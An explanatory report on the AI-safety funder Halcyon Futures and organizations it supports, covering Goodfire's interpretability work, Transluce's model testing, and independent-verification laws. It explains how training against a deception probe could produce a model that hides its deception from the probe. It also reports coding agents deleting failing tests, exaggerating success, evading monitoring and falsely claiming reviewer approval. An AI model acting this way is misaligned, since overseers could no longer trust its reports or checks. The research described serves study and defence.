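# Organizations launched or backed by Halcyon Futures

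## What Halcyon Futures does and how its claims can be checked

Halcyon Futures is a San Francisco nonprofit that gives grants to people and organizations working on the safety and security of artificial intelligence (AI), and helps start new organizations in that field. Mike McCormick, a former venture capitalist, founded and runs it. An associated venture fund, Halcyon Ventures, invests in startups with similar aims. The two support organizations ranging from research nonprofits to companies that insure AI products. Some of these organizations work on biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks.

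Most public information about Halcyon comes from Halcyon itself or from databases that copy its descriptions. How much readers can trust a statement therefore depends a good deal on who made it.

### From venture capital to grants

McCormick worked on startups in San Francisco from about 2011, ran his own small venture firm for two or three years, and then joined GPV (GreatPoint Ventures), which manages more than $1 billion. He was a partner there until 2022. He describes what followed at length in *Mike McCormick*, a Delphi Podcast interview that the podcast's host, Tommy Shaughnessy, published on 9 October 2025. The COVID pandemic had persuaded McCormick that the near future could look nothing like the present, and by 2022 he had come to think that superhuman AI might arrive within his lifetime. He could have stayed at GPV and become a senior partner, but he left to work on that.

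Sources disagree on when Halcyon began. McCormick gives 2023 in a first-person profile reproduced in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, an entry in an investor database, and in the October 2025 interview he also put the start "two years ago". An unsigned online copy of his career history, *Mike Mccormick*, gives 2022. McCormick said that after leaving GPV he made grants in AI safety and biosecurity for a time, and that this work led him to start Halcyon. So the work probably began in 2022 and the organization in 2023. *Mike McCormick*, his short biography on the website of MATS, a program that pairs fellows in AI safety with mentors, fits this reading. It dates his grants, investments and incubation work from 2022 and gives no founding date for Halcyon. The career history also says that McCormick himself received a grant in 2023–2024 to explore new models of "entrepreneurial philanthropy",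 so he may have been supported by something like a career grant at about the time he began making them.

Halcyon added the fund later. The career history dates it to 2025, and McCormick said in October of that year that it was a recent addition. Investors usually make money first and give it away afterwards, and McCormick had two reasons for reversing that order. At GPV he had to convince an investment committee as well as himself, which was hard when the idea was odd. The larger reason was that venture capital is, in his words, a "really narrow tool". It can buy part of a company but can't pay for policy work, most academic research or public communication, and he expected many of the solutions to come from those areas. He added the fund once he was convinced that large companies would solve a big part of the problem too.

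Halcyon's money comes from two groups. Philanthropic donors fund the nonprofit and expect no money back. Limited partners, the outside investors in a venture fund, supply the fund's capital and hope for a profit. McCormick said the limited partners share Halcyon's mission, but he named no one in either group when he described them. It is therefore unclear from his description whether the same people fund both the nonprofit and the venture fund, and whether any of them also give directly to the organizations Halcyon supports.

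McCormick said in October 2025 that Halcyon had about three staff. He is the fund's only general partner and decides what it invests in. He said he relies on an advisory board that includes people who lead alignment research (work on making AI systems act as intended) at the AI company Anthropic and cybersecurity at Google DeepMind.

### What a founder receives and what Halcyon gets in return

Halcyon's support usually begins with introductions. McCormick said that Halcyon has made no grant to most of the people it works with, since many are already wealthy or can change careers quickly without help. They want company, but a 40-year-old who has built a large business might find an AI safety conference full of 23-year-olds and drift away. Halcyon holds retreats and dinners to introduce such people to peers, researchers and donors. In return, it gets to know many capable people before they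 commit to anything.

For people who do need money, the next step is a career grant, which lets them leave a job and explore a new project before any organization exists. Halcyon offered one to Eric Ho while he was still running another company. Ho talked to his board and left, and Halcyon then made the grant to him and his future co-founder. The two went on to start Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. The grant is a gift, so Halcyon earns nothing from it directly, but it gives Halcyon time to get to know founders before investing. McCormick said he had known such founders for more than a year by the time he invested, while an ordinary venture investor may have two days.

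Halcyon may make a founding grant once an organization exists to receive it. A grant is the natural way to support a nonprofit, which has no shares to sell. The grant gives the organization its first working money to do something Halcyon wants done.

Incubation is a looser term that means helping to create an organization, whether with money, a co-founder or a board member. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists seed funding, introductions to co-founders, board participation and operational support among the things Halcyon offers. No public threshold defines how much of this help makes an organization "incubated", so the term could cover a founder who met a partner at a retreat as well as one who received a year of pay, a first check and a board member. A board seat, unlike a grant, also gives Halcyon a formal say in how the organization is run. McCormick's career history lists one such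 seat, at the research lab Transluce, from 2024.

When Halcyon Ventures invests in a company, it buys shares, and the fund's investors gain if the company grows in value. McCormick wants Halcyon to be the first investor in companies whose founders it has helped, but by his estimate only a quarter to a third of the fund's investments had come about that way. The rest went to companies that were already raising a first or second round. A company in the fund's portfolio may therefore have received only money from Halcyon, in which case Halcyon backed the company but didn't launch it.

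McCormick looks to back founders who have unusual experience with the exact problem they're tackling and have shown commitment, such as by leaving an easier and better-paid career. He also likes founders to show an interest in how the company will be governed, such as by appointing independent directors or registering as a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders.

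McCormick compared the nonprofit to a venture firm's "platform team", the staff who build relationships for the firm's investors and companies, and he acknowledged that the fund benefits from the nonprofit's work. Awkwardly, this means donors who expect no return are paying for introductions that may later make money for the fund's limited partners. The donors may be content with that if they think the companies do good. But McCormick runs both the nonprofit and the fund, and he has said he enjoys not having an investment committee.

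### Priorities in 2026

Halcyon's call for fellows in the 2026 MATS program is its clearest recent statement of what it wants to support. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes a mentoring stream in the San Francisco Bay Area for people who want to build a product or an organization. Matican, who mentors the stream with McCormick, is an investor and grantmaker at Halcyon who previously worked at the venture firm Bessemer.

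The stream covers three technical areas. In AI safety and alignment, the two mentors list interpretability (research on how a model's internal computations produce its behavior), methods for humans to supervise systems more capable than themselves, AI control (keeping a system safe even if it is untrustworthy), and the moral status of AI systems. In biosecurity, they list screening of synthetic DNA orders, early detection of new pathogens, broad-spectrum medicines, better protective equipment, and ultraviolet light that disinfects the air. In cybersecurity, they list defenses against AI-driven attacks and the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that someone stealing a model would be after.

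Technical fellows choose their own projects. Halcyon expects them to arrive with rough ideas and start building, and does not ask for a polished pitch. For the more general posts, Halcyon has chosen the project itself, which is to go through thousands of people in its contact database and match them with its portfolio companies and other priorities. This fits McCormick's view that talent is scarcer than money and that good leaders will find both the money and the staff.

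### The Alignment Project

Halcyon also joined the Alignment Project, a research fund it did not start. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads the project. The UK government's launch announcement of 30 July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the fund at more than £15 million and named Halcyon as one of nine partners, along with Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The project offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, cloud computing, and venture capital from private funders.

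In February 2026 the total rose to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff cut them to 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The institute now puts the first round at over £27 million for over 60 projects, and lists fifteen partners besides itself. It had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but it has since closed applications and called a similar program in 2026 unlikely, according to its *The Alignment Project*.

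The size of Halcyon's contribution is unknown. The government gave a figure for OpenAI's contribution (£5.6 million) but not for Halcyon's, and it did not specify whether Halcyon was providing grant money or was willing to invest in startups. The 60 projects are therefore the institute's grantees, and counting them among the organizations Halcyon launched would be a mistake.

### The totals

Halcyon's own count of organizations, and of the money they have raised, has grown over time. Three versions are in circulation.

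| Where the figure appears | Organizations | Money they raised | Period given |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCormick on The Delphi Podcast, October 2025 | 16 | about $250 million | two years |
| McCormick's profile on Founder Lodge, undated, beside deals from May 2026 | more than 20 | more than $300 million | two years |
| Granted AI, undated | 20 | more than $350 million | 24 months |

The first two statements are McCormick's own words. The third rests on a grant directory alone, so the $350 million is best treated as a lead until Halcyon confirms it. All three give a period of two years, although the sum grew by $100 million, which suggests that somebody updated the total and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The verbs also differ. McCormick "started" 16 organizations in the interview and "helped founders launch" more than 20 in the profile, while Granted AI describes Halcyon as incubating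 20. None of the three lists the organizations counted or how much each one raised.

The total counts money that other investors and donors gave to the organizations, most of it presumably after Halcyon's help. If Halcyon gives a founder $100,000 and venture firms later put $50 million into the company, the whole $50 million can count toward the total. A few large rounds could make up most of it.

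The total also doesn't measure Halcyon's effect. Halcyon seeks out people who have already built companies or run large teams, and such people can raise money more easily than most, even without a grant. When Shaughnessy asked McCormick why these founders don't raise $20 million from an ordinary venture firm, McCormick answered, "They could, some of them do." Particular cases are better evidence of an effect. McCormick recalled asking Ho whether he would leave his company if Halcyon gave him a grant, and Ho said yes. This is one person's recollection, but it bears on what would have happened without the grant.

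### Confirmed, claimed and listed ties

The links between Halcyon and particular organizations vary in how well the evidence supports them, and three grades are enough to sort them.

A *confirmed tie* is a link that the supported organization has stated publicly. The Alignment Project has a confirmed tie to Halcyon because the institute that runs it names Halcyon as a partner. Confirmation establishes that the relationship exists, but it may not show how much money was given or whether the help mattered.

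A *claimed tie* is one stated by Halcyon or its staff, with no statement found from the other party. Such a tie is probably real, since Halcyon should know whom it has paid. The size of Halcyon's role is less certain, because it depends on its reputation for finding founders and so has a reason to describe its part generously.

A *listed tie* appears only in an investor database or another third-party listing. Fundable's *Halcyon Futures* describes Halcyon as a venture capital firm in Santa Monica and lists the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio as its only investment. Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures* lists the fund as a participant in a $4.2 million round for a company called Asymmetric in January 2026. Founder Lodge lists a round of the same size, dated a day later, under Halcyon's name without mentioning Asymmetric, so a hasty reader would think Halcyon had raised the money. Such listings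 are useful for finding names to check.

The names come from three sources. In the interview, McCormick named Goodfire and the AI Underwriting Company. Granted AI lists Goodfire, Transluce, Fathom, Andon Labs and Archia, and puts the fund's portfolio at 13 or more companies. McCormick's career history adds Gray Swan, Softmax, Lucid Computing, Haize Labs and Musubi. Its heading combines the fund's investments with "previous investments", so some of these may be older investments that Halcyon Ventures didn't make.

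Searches also turn up several unrelated bodies called Halcyon. One sells protection against ransomware, and FF News' *Halcyon Closes $50M in Series A Funding* reported its funding round. Another is an accelerator for social enterprises in Washington, DC, that Sachiko Kuno and Kate Goodall founded in 2014. It too began as an incubator and later moved into financing. It works with an investment group called Halcyon Venture Partners, which is easily confused with Halcyon Ventures, though it describes that group's team as distinct from its own. VCAonline's *Halcyon raises $10.8 million seed round* (2024) is about an energy-data company that, like Halcyon Futures, is in San Francisco.

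## Goodfire and Transluce: understanding and testing AI models

Goodfire and Transluce both study what AI models do and why. Goodfire is a company that works mainly on the computations inside models, and Transluce is a nonprofit that works mainly on how models behave. Transluce acknowledges Halcyon's support on its website, but Goodfire never mentions Halcyon in its funding announcements.

### How Goodfire started

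Goodfire is a public benefit corporation in San Francisco. *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, a company announcement by Deng (2024), describes the backgrounds of its three founders. Eric Ho, the chief executive, had founded RippleMatch, a recruiting startup. Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, was RippleMatch's founding engineer and led its machine learning team. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, had founded the interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab.

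McCormick told The Delphi Podcast in October 2025 that Halcyon gave career grants to Ho and to RippleMatch's head of AI, who must be Balsam. Halcyon then held a retreat where the two met AI researchers and other founders. McCormick said they had not yet settled on a subject and came across interpretability along the way. After they started Goodfire, Halcyon invested in its seed round, the first money a startup raises from investors. McGrath, the founder with the scientific expertise, seems to have come to Goodfire by another route, and there is no sign that Halcyon recruited him. According to Contrary Research, he left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to work on next.

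McCormick didn't give amounts or exact dates for the grants, but they were probably made between 2022 and early 2024. He recalled that Ho began worrying about AI "two or three years ago", meaning 2022 or 2023, while still running RippleMatch. Fast Company reported that Ho left his earlier company in 2022. Goodfire announced its seed round in August 2024.

It is less clear who made the seed investment in Goodfire. McCormick's career history dates Halcyon Ventures to 2025, the year after the seed round. Either the fund began earlier, or the money came from the nonprofit or from McCormick personally. His statement, "We invested in the seed", is consistent with all three possibilities.

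Goodfire has announced three rounds totaling $207 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the $7 million seed round. Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025, which Anthropic joined, as Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports. In February 2026, B Capital led a $150 million round that valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. None of the three announcements names Halcyon, but all of them mention unnamed investors, so a small early check could easily go unmentioned. Halcyon's tie to Goodfire is therefore claimed but not confirmed by the announcements, though McCormick's account is specific and Ho could easily contradict it if it were wrong.

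### Looking inside a model

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. Researchers have often found neurons that respond to more than one thing, which makes a network harder to understand. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cars and cats.

The usual explanation is that a model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across several of them. For example, a model with two neurons, A and B, might represent a cat with the activations (1, 0), a car with (0, 1), and a bridge with (0.7, 0.7). Neuron A responds to both cats and bridges, so someone watching only that neuron couldn't tell which one the model was representing. The model can still work despite this overlap as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

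A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It converts the activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training tries to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here x is the original activations, x̂ is the rebuilt ones and fᵢ are the features. The left-hand term measures the rebuilding error. The right-hand term penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Together they push the autoencoder to rebuild the activations accurately while leaving most features at zero.

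If the activations are (0.7, 0.7), the autoencoder could rebuild them from "cat" and "car" at 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4, or from "bridge" alone at 1. Both are accurate, but training favors "bridge" because its total is lower. Training doesn't name the features, so researchers work out what each one means by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Researchers can also use features to change what a model does. If they raise "bridge" from 0 to 1, they add 0.7 to both neurons, and the rest of the network processes the text as though it had mentioned a bridge. An answer about dinner might then drift toward bridges. Lowering a feature has the opposite effect, so in principle someone could weaken an unwanted tendency without retraining the model. Goodfire let customers adjust features this way through a platform called Ember.

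Goodfire has since moved on from this picture. By March 2026, McGrath was stressing newer methods that study the geometric shapes concepts form inside a model, as he explained in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had earlier worked on interpretability at OpenAI, went further in a 26,000-word post in 2026. He argued that the neuron for cars and cats was responding to a V shape that both share. If he is right, researchers had misread a neuron that stood for only one thing.

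Goodfire also tested whether neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes an experiment in which Goodfire researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in part of a model. The model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. A small share of the activations therefore accounts for most of the model's performance at any given moment, so researchers have far less to inspect. The researchers also found that most neurons had a single role.

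However, an average can hide rare behavior, which safety researchers worry about most, and the discarded activations might matter in just those cases. testingthewaters also pointed out that nobody outside the big labs knows whether the result holds for the labs' private models. Critics were harder on Cammarata's post. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

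Goodfire's practical results don't depend on settling that argument. For example, Goodfire trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate whether the model is hallucinating, or making up false statements. It used the probe to steer the model as it wrote and as a source of reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score. Goodfire reported that hallucinations fell by half.

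Goodfire has also applied its methods to biology. Its researchers examined a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on data about chemical marks on DNA, and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

### The dispute over training

The hallucination experiment was an early step in a larger plan. Developers usually train a model on data and find out afterwards what it has learned. In February 2026, McGrath proposed an alternative in an essay for Goodfire called *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*. Researchers would use interpretability tools to predict what a piece of data would teach the model, then intervene to change what it learns. If examples of polite customer service would also teach a model to agree with customers who are wrong, researchers would try to make it learn only the politeness.

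In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute behind the Olmo language models, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open models and training data to trace unwanted behavior back to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the broader gains from the training.

Some safety researchers call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" because it could make interpretability tools unreliable. Suppose developers use a probe that detects deception inside a model, and penalize the model whenever the probe detects it. The model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by deceiving people with a pattern of activations that the probe doesn't recognize, and the training process has no way to favor honesty. The developers might end up with a deceptive model and a probe that can no longer detect its deception.

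*Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to McGrath's plan. The post acknowledged that Goodfire's approach might be different, because the company splits each training update into meaningful components and chooses which to apply. That would solve the problem if researchers could identify every component correctly. They can't yet, so the model could still learn something unwanted from a part of the update that nobody understands.

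According to Rosa Del Mar's (2026) summary of the Cognitive Revolution interview, Goodfire replied that it would not at present use reinforcement learning on a model's internal states to reduce deception. It would work on measurable problems such as hallucinations. It also adopted the principle "first do no harm", meaning it would not disrupt plans to keep interpretability tools as a final test of a model. McGrath acknowledged that many researchers think the approach is hard and possibly doomed.

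Starting with hallucinations makes sense because people can check a model's claims against the facts without looking inside it. If a model had merely learned to get past the probe, its error rate would reveal that. Deception is harder to check from outside, which is why researchers want interpretability tools. Goodfire's reply therefore covers its current work but leaves open whether the method could ever be safe for deception, where it would matter most.

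A researcher who has worked on such methods defended Goodfire in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, noting that others in AI safety, including fellows at Anthropic, had studied them too. The researcher argued that it would be a mistake not to find out whether they help, but was unsure whether using them on the most advanced models would do more good than harm. This is a strong case for experiments on small models, where a failure would matter little, but a much weaker one for putting the methods into products.

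### How Transluce tests models

Transluce tests how the same models behave, though it also does some interpretability research. Jacob Steinhardt, its chief executive, leads an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. He founded Transluce with Sarah Schwettmann, its chief scientist, who had already started two nonprofits. Transluce launched in October 2024 and is a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt US charity.

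On its company page, Transluce thanks Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures for their support, which confirms the tie but gives no amount or date. According to his career history, McCormick joined the board in 2024, so Halcyon was probably involved near the start. The acknowledgment doesn't show whether Halcyon incubated Transluce or was only a donor with a board seat.

Transluce's best-known tool, Docent, uses AI to search and compare transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. Each transcript records the agent's reasoning, the commands it ran and the results. A transcript can run to hundreds of lines, and a test may produce thousands of transcripts, far more than people can read. Users can open the transcripts to check what Docent finds.

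Transluce gave an example in *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026). Terminal-Bench measures how well models carry out complex tasks by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had unexpectedly scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex. Transluce reran the test and found a larger gap of 11.4 points. It then used Docent to compare the newer model's failures with the older model's successes on the same tasks.

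The newer model timed out in 49% of cases, against 29% for the older one, and the test's instructions didn't mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer one scored 7 points higher. This shows that the score partly measured speed, but it doesn't prove that the newer model is better overall, because leaving out the other tasks may also remove the hardest ones.

An AI that reads transcripts can misread the data or pick examples that fit a story. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The AI sets out its analysis in a standard format, and a web page displays each step so a person can check it.

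Transcripts only contain behavior that has already happened. To find more, Transluce trains "investigator agents", models that write prompts meant to provoke a particular behavior in another model. But if a model does something only once in 100,000 answers, an investigator could try thousands of prompts without a success to learn from. Transluce therefore calculates a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers would fit a written description, which gives the investigator a score to improve even before the behavior appears. 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, *3b1b Talent*, outlines the method. Transluce used it to find that some openly available models tended to recommend self-harm to users.

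It has also measured bad behavior in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, some from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce's own work. It found severe cases of agents exaggerating their success and of agents evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted a failing test and then reported that it had converted them all. Others claimed approval from a reviewer that had not given it. The sessions may not be typical of all coding work, but they were real jobs, which agents are less likely to treat as tests.

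Transluce also investigates incidents on the public internet. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports failed hacking attempts by AI agents. Two of its authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which Halcyon also backs.

More than 25 organizations have used Docent, according to a fundraising appeal that Transluce posted on the donation site Manifund. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the evaluation group METR, government evaluators and the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Anthropic used Docent in its safety analysis of Claude 4 before releasing the model. The appeal doesn't show how much each organization relied on the tool.

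### Publishing, selling and staying independent

In November 2026 both organizations agreed to work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named them as outside assessors, along with the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI said the findings would be mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire would also publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

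Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, due to start in early December, in which Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI will cover the computing costs but will not pay Transluce. Transluce will have editorial control over its report, though OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce may say publicly if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions.

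Transluce's staff will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Although Transluce is a nonprofit, a condition of this access is that it can't publish results about the model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public won't, even though it has the least chance to examine unreleased models itself.

Goodfire can raise far more money than Transluce, whose fundraising target for the year was $11 million, about a fourteenth of Goodfire's latest round. Transluce can sell services, and earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding at the time of its appeal, but it has no shares to offer investors. It uses donations to build tools that anyone can use. Goodfire also publishes research, but it works with a few selected partners, and its investors expect it to make money from what it learns.

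Those investors include Anthropic. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* describes the investment as Anthropic's first direct one in another company. Menlo has a seat on Goodfire's board and runs a fund with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore owns part of Goodfire, which works inside Anthropic's main rival.

The rival, OpenAI, also explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Mowshowitz, in his account of that report, says Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but a company that can sell itself to the developer it is assessing has a conflict of interest that a charity doesn't.

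Transluce also has ties to AI developers. In 2025, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and it had done no paid evaluations as of the policy's last update. But if the donors' holdings are mostly shares in their employers, a damaging report on Anthropic could reduce the wealth of people who provide nearly a third of Transluce's income. Transluce publishes the percentage of its revenue that comes from these employees every year.

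Halcyon may have a financial stake in Goodfire, but it can't have one in Transluce. If Halcyon kept its shares from Goodfire's seed round, it would have profited from a sale of the company to OpenAI.

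## Fathom and AVERI: outside checks on AI companies

OpenAI chose Goodfire and Transluce as assessors and agreed on the terms with them privately. Fathom and AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), both US nonprofits, want outside checks to follow standards that AI companies don't set for themselves. Fathom designs policies and promotes laws, while AVERI studies how auditors should examine the companies that build the most advanced models.

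### Fathom and its funding

Fathom launched in July 2024. Its team page lists Andrew Freedman and Bri Treece as co-founders. Freedman, formerly chief strategy officer, is now chief executive, and Treece is president. Fathom runs the Ashby Workshops, a series of meetings on AI policy. Its affiliates include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance.

Halcyon's connection to Fathom is unclear. The directory Granted AI lists Fathom among the organizations Halcyon has supported but gives no amount or date, and Fathom doesn't mention Halcyon where it describes its team and funding.

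Fathom describes its funders as philanthropists. It refuses donations from all corporations, including AI developers, and from foreign entities linked to "countries of concern". Its published rules would allow a grant from Halcyon, which is a nonprofit. They would also allow a gift from someone who became rich by working at an AI company, because they cover corporations but not their employees.

### How independent verification would work

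Fathom's main proposal is a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI products. Fathom argues that AI changes too quickly for regulators and is too complex for most of them to assess, and that companies have too little reason to put the public first.

The government would first choose an outcome, such as a limit on how often a chatbot may encourage self-harm. It would then license several IVOs, which would devise their own tests and compete for developers' business. One might simulate thousands of conversations with distressed teenagers, while another might read a sample of real ones. A developer would hire an IVO to decide whether its product met the government's standard. If an IVO did poor work, the government could take away its license.

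In return, developers could advertise that their product had passed, and they would have some protection in court. Fathom describes this protection as either "a rebuttable presumption of compliance" or supporting evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose a family sues over harm from a chatbot that an IVO has approved. With a presumption, the court assumes that the developer met the standard unless the family can show otherwise. If the approval is only evidence, the court weighs it along with the other evidence.

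### California's law

California was the first state to pass a law on IVOs. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, SB 813, and Fathom was involved early. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January 2026 draft, lists Fathom as the bill's "source", meaning its sponsor. The governor's panel of AI experts also supported the idea, and McNerney's office traces the law to the panel's recommendation.

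The bill's January draft would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to decide how organizations can apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them, and when it may suspend or remove them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must also report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that bear on its independence.

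The law is much weaker than Fathom's proposal. No developer has to hire an IVO. The agency must set criteria for the verifiers, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for AI systems, and applicants propose their own benchmarks. The law also gives developers less protection in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", and it creates no presumption in the developer's favor.

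The law gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write its rules, but Newsom moved the deadline to 1 May 2027 in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September. In the order, Newsom also told the agency to study stronger measures, including placing IVOs inside the largest developers' offices, having IVOs verify the developers' safety reports, and requiring advanced models to have a "kill switch" that IVOs would test regularly.

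The administration published an 85-page report on such measures in November. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on it, and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could prepare before the bills passed. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, adds that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra also wants to put independent verification into law. McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, which would add much of what SB 813 lacks.

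Fathom can take some credit for SB 813, but there is less reason to credit it with this later burst of activity. Newsom's order cites recent events as the reason for urgency, including AI agents that hacked other companies and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal is closer to Fathom's model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department, who would license IVOs.

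The bill applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their duties grow with their size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
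| Large | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The annual auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. The bill also bars a developer from hiring an annual auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, so Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic while Anthropic owns part of it.

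The IVO deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

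That standard leaves a great deal to the IVO's judgment. Suppose a model will probably bring benefits worth $100 billion but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the IVO puts the chance of disaster at 9%, the expected cost is $90 billion and the model passes. At 11%, the expected cost is $110 billion and the model fails, but nobody can estimate such chances to within two percentage points.

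The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the IVO to report at least every six months and to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether that response is adequate. The developer must publish the report, but it can redact trade secrets and security information. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

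Short of such an emergency, the IVO has little power to make a developer improve. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or not filing a response. The bill lists no fine for filing a response and then ignoring the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Miranda Bogen of the advocacy group CDT, who formerly led responsible-AI work at Meta, has a similar concern about audits in general. She argues that outside testing alone won't make advanced models safe, and wants audits that can change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

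This bill would instead give legal protection to the IVOs themselves, making them immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries that result from an IVO's willful misconduct. The official summary describes no similar immunity for developers, but the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on them in safety reporting, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks.

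This puts Fathom's federal and state efforts somewhat at odds. Much of SB 813 might survive the federal bill because it is voluntary. But California is now considering measures such as compulsory evaluations and IVOs inside developers' offices, which look like the kind of duties the federal bill would block.

Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the first federal blueprint for independent verification. The bill closely resembles Fathom's proposal, but a statement of support doesn't show that Fathom wrote any of it. King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most promising bill so far on the risks of advanced AI. The foundation's executive director and one of its senior fellows are Fathom affiliates. An earlier bipartisan proposal also included licensed independent verification organizations, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation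 bill* reported industry objections to that proposal's audits and data-sharing requirements.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day, but lists no action after that. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again.

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

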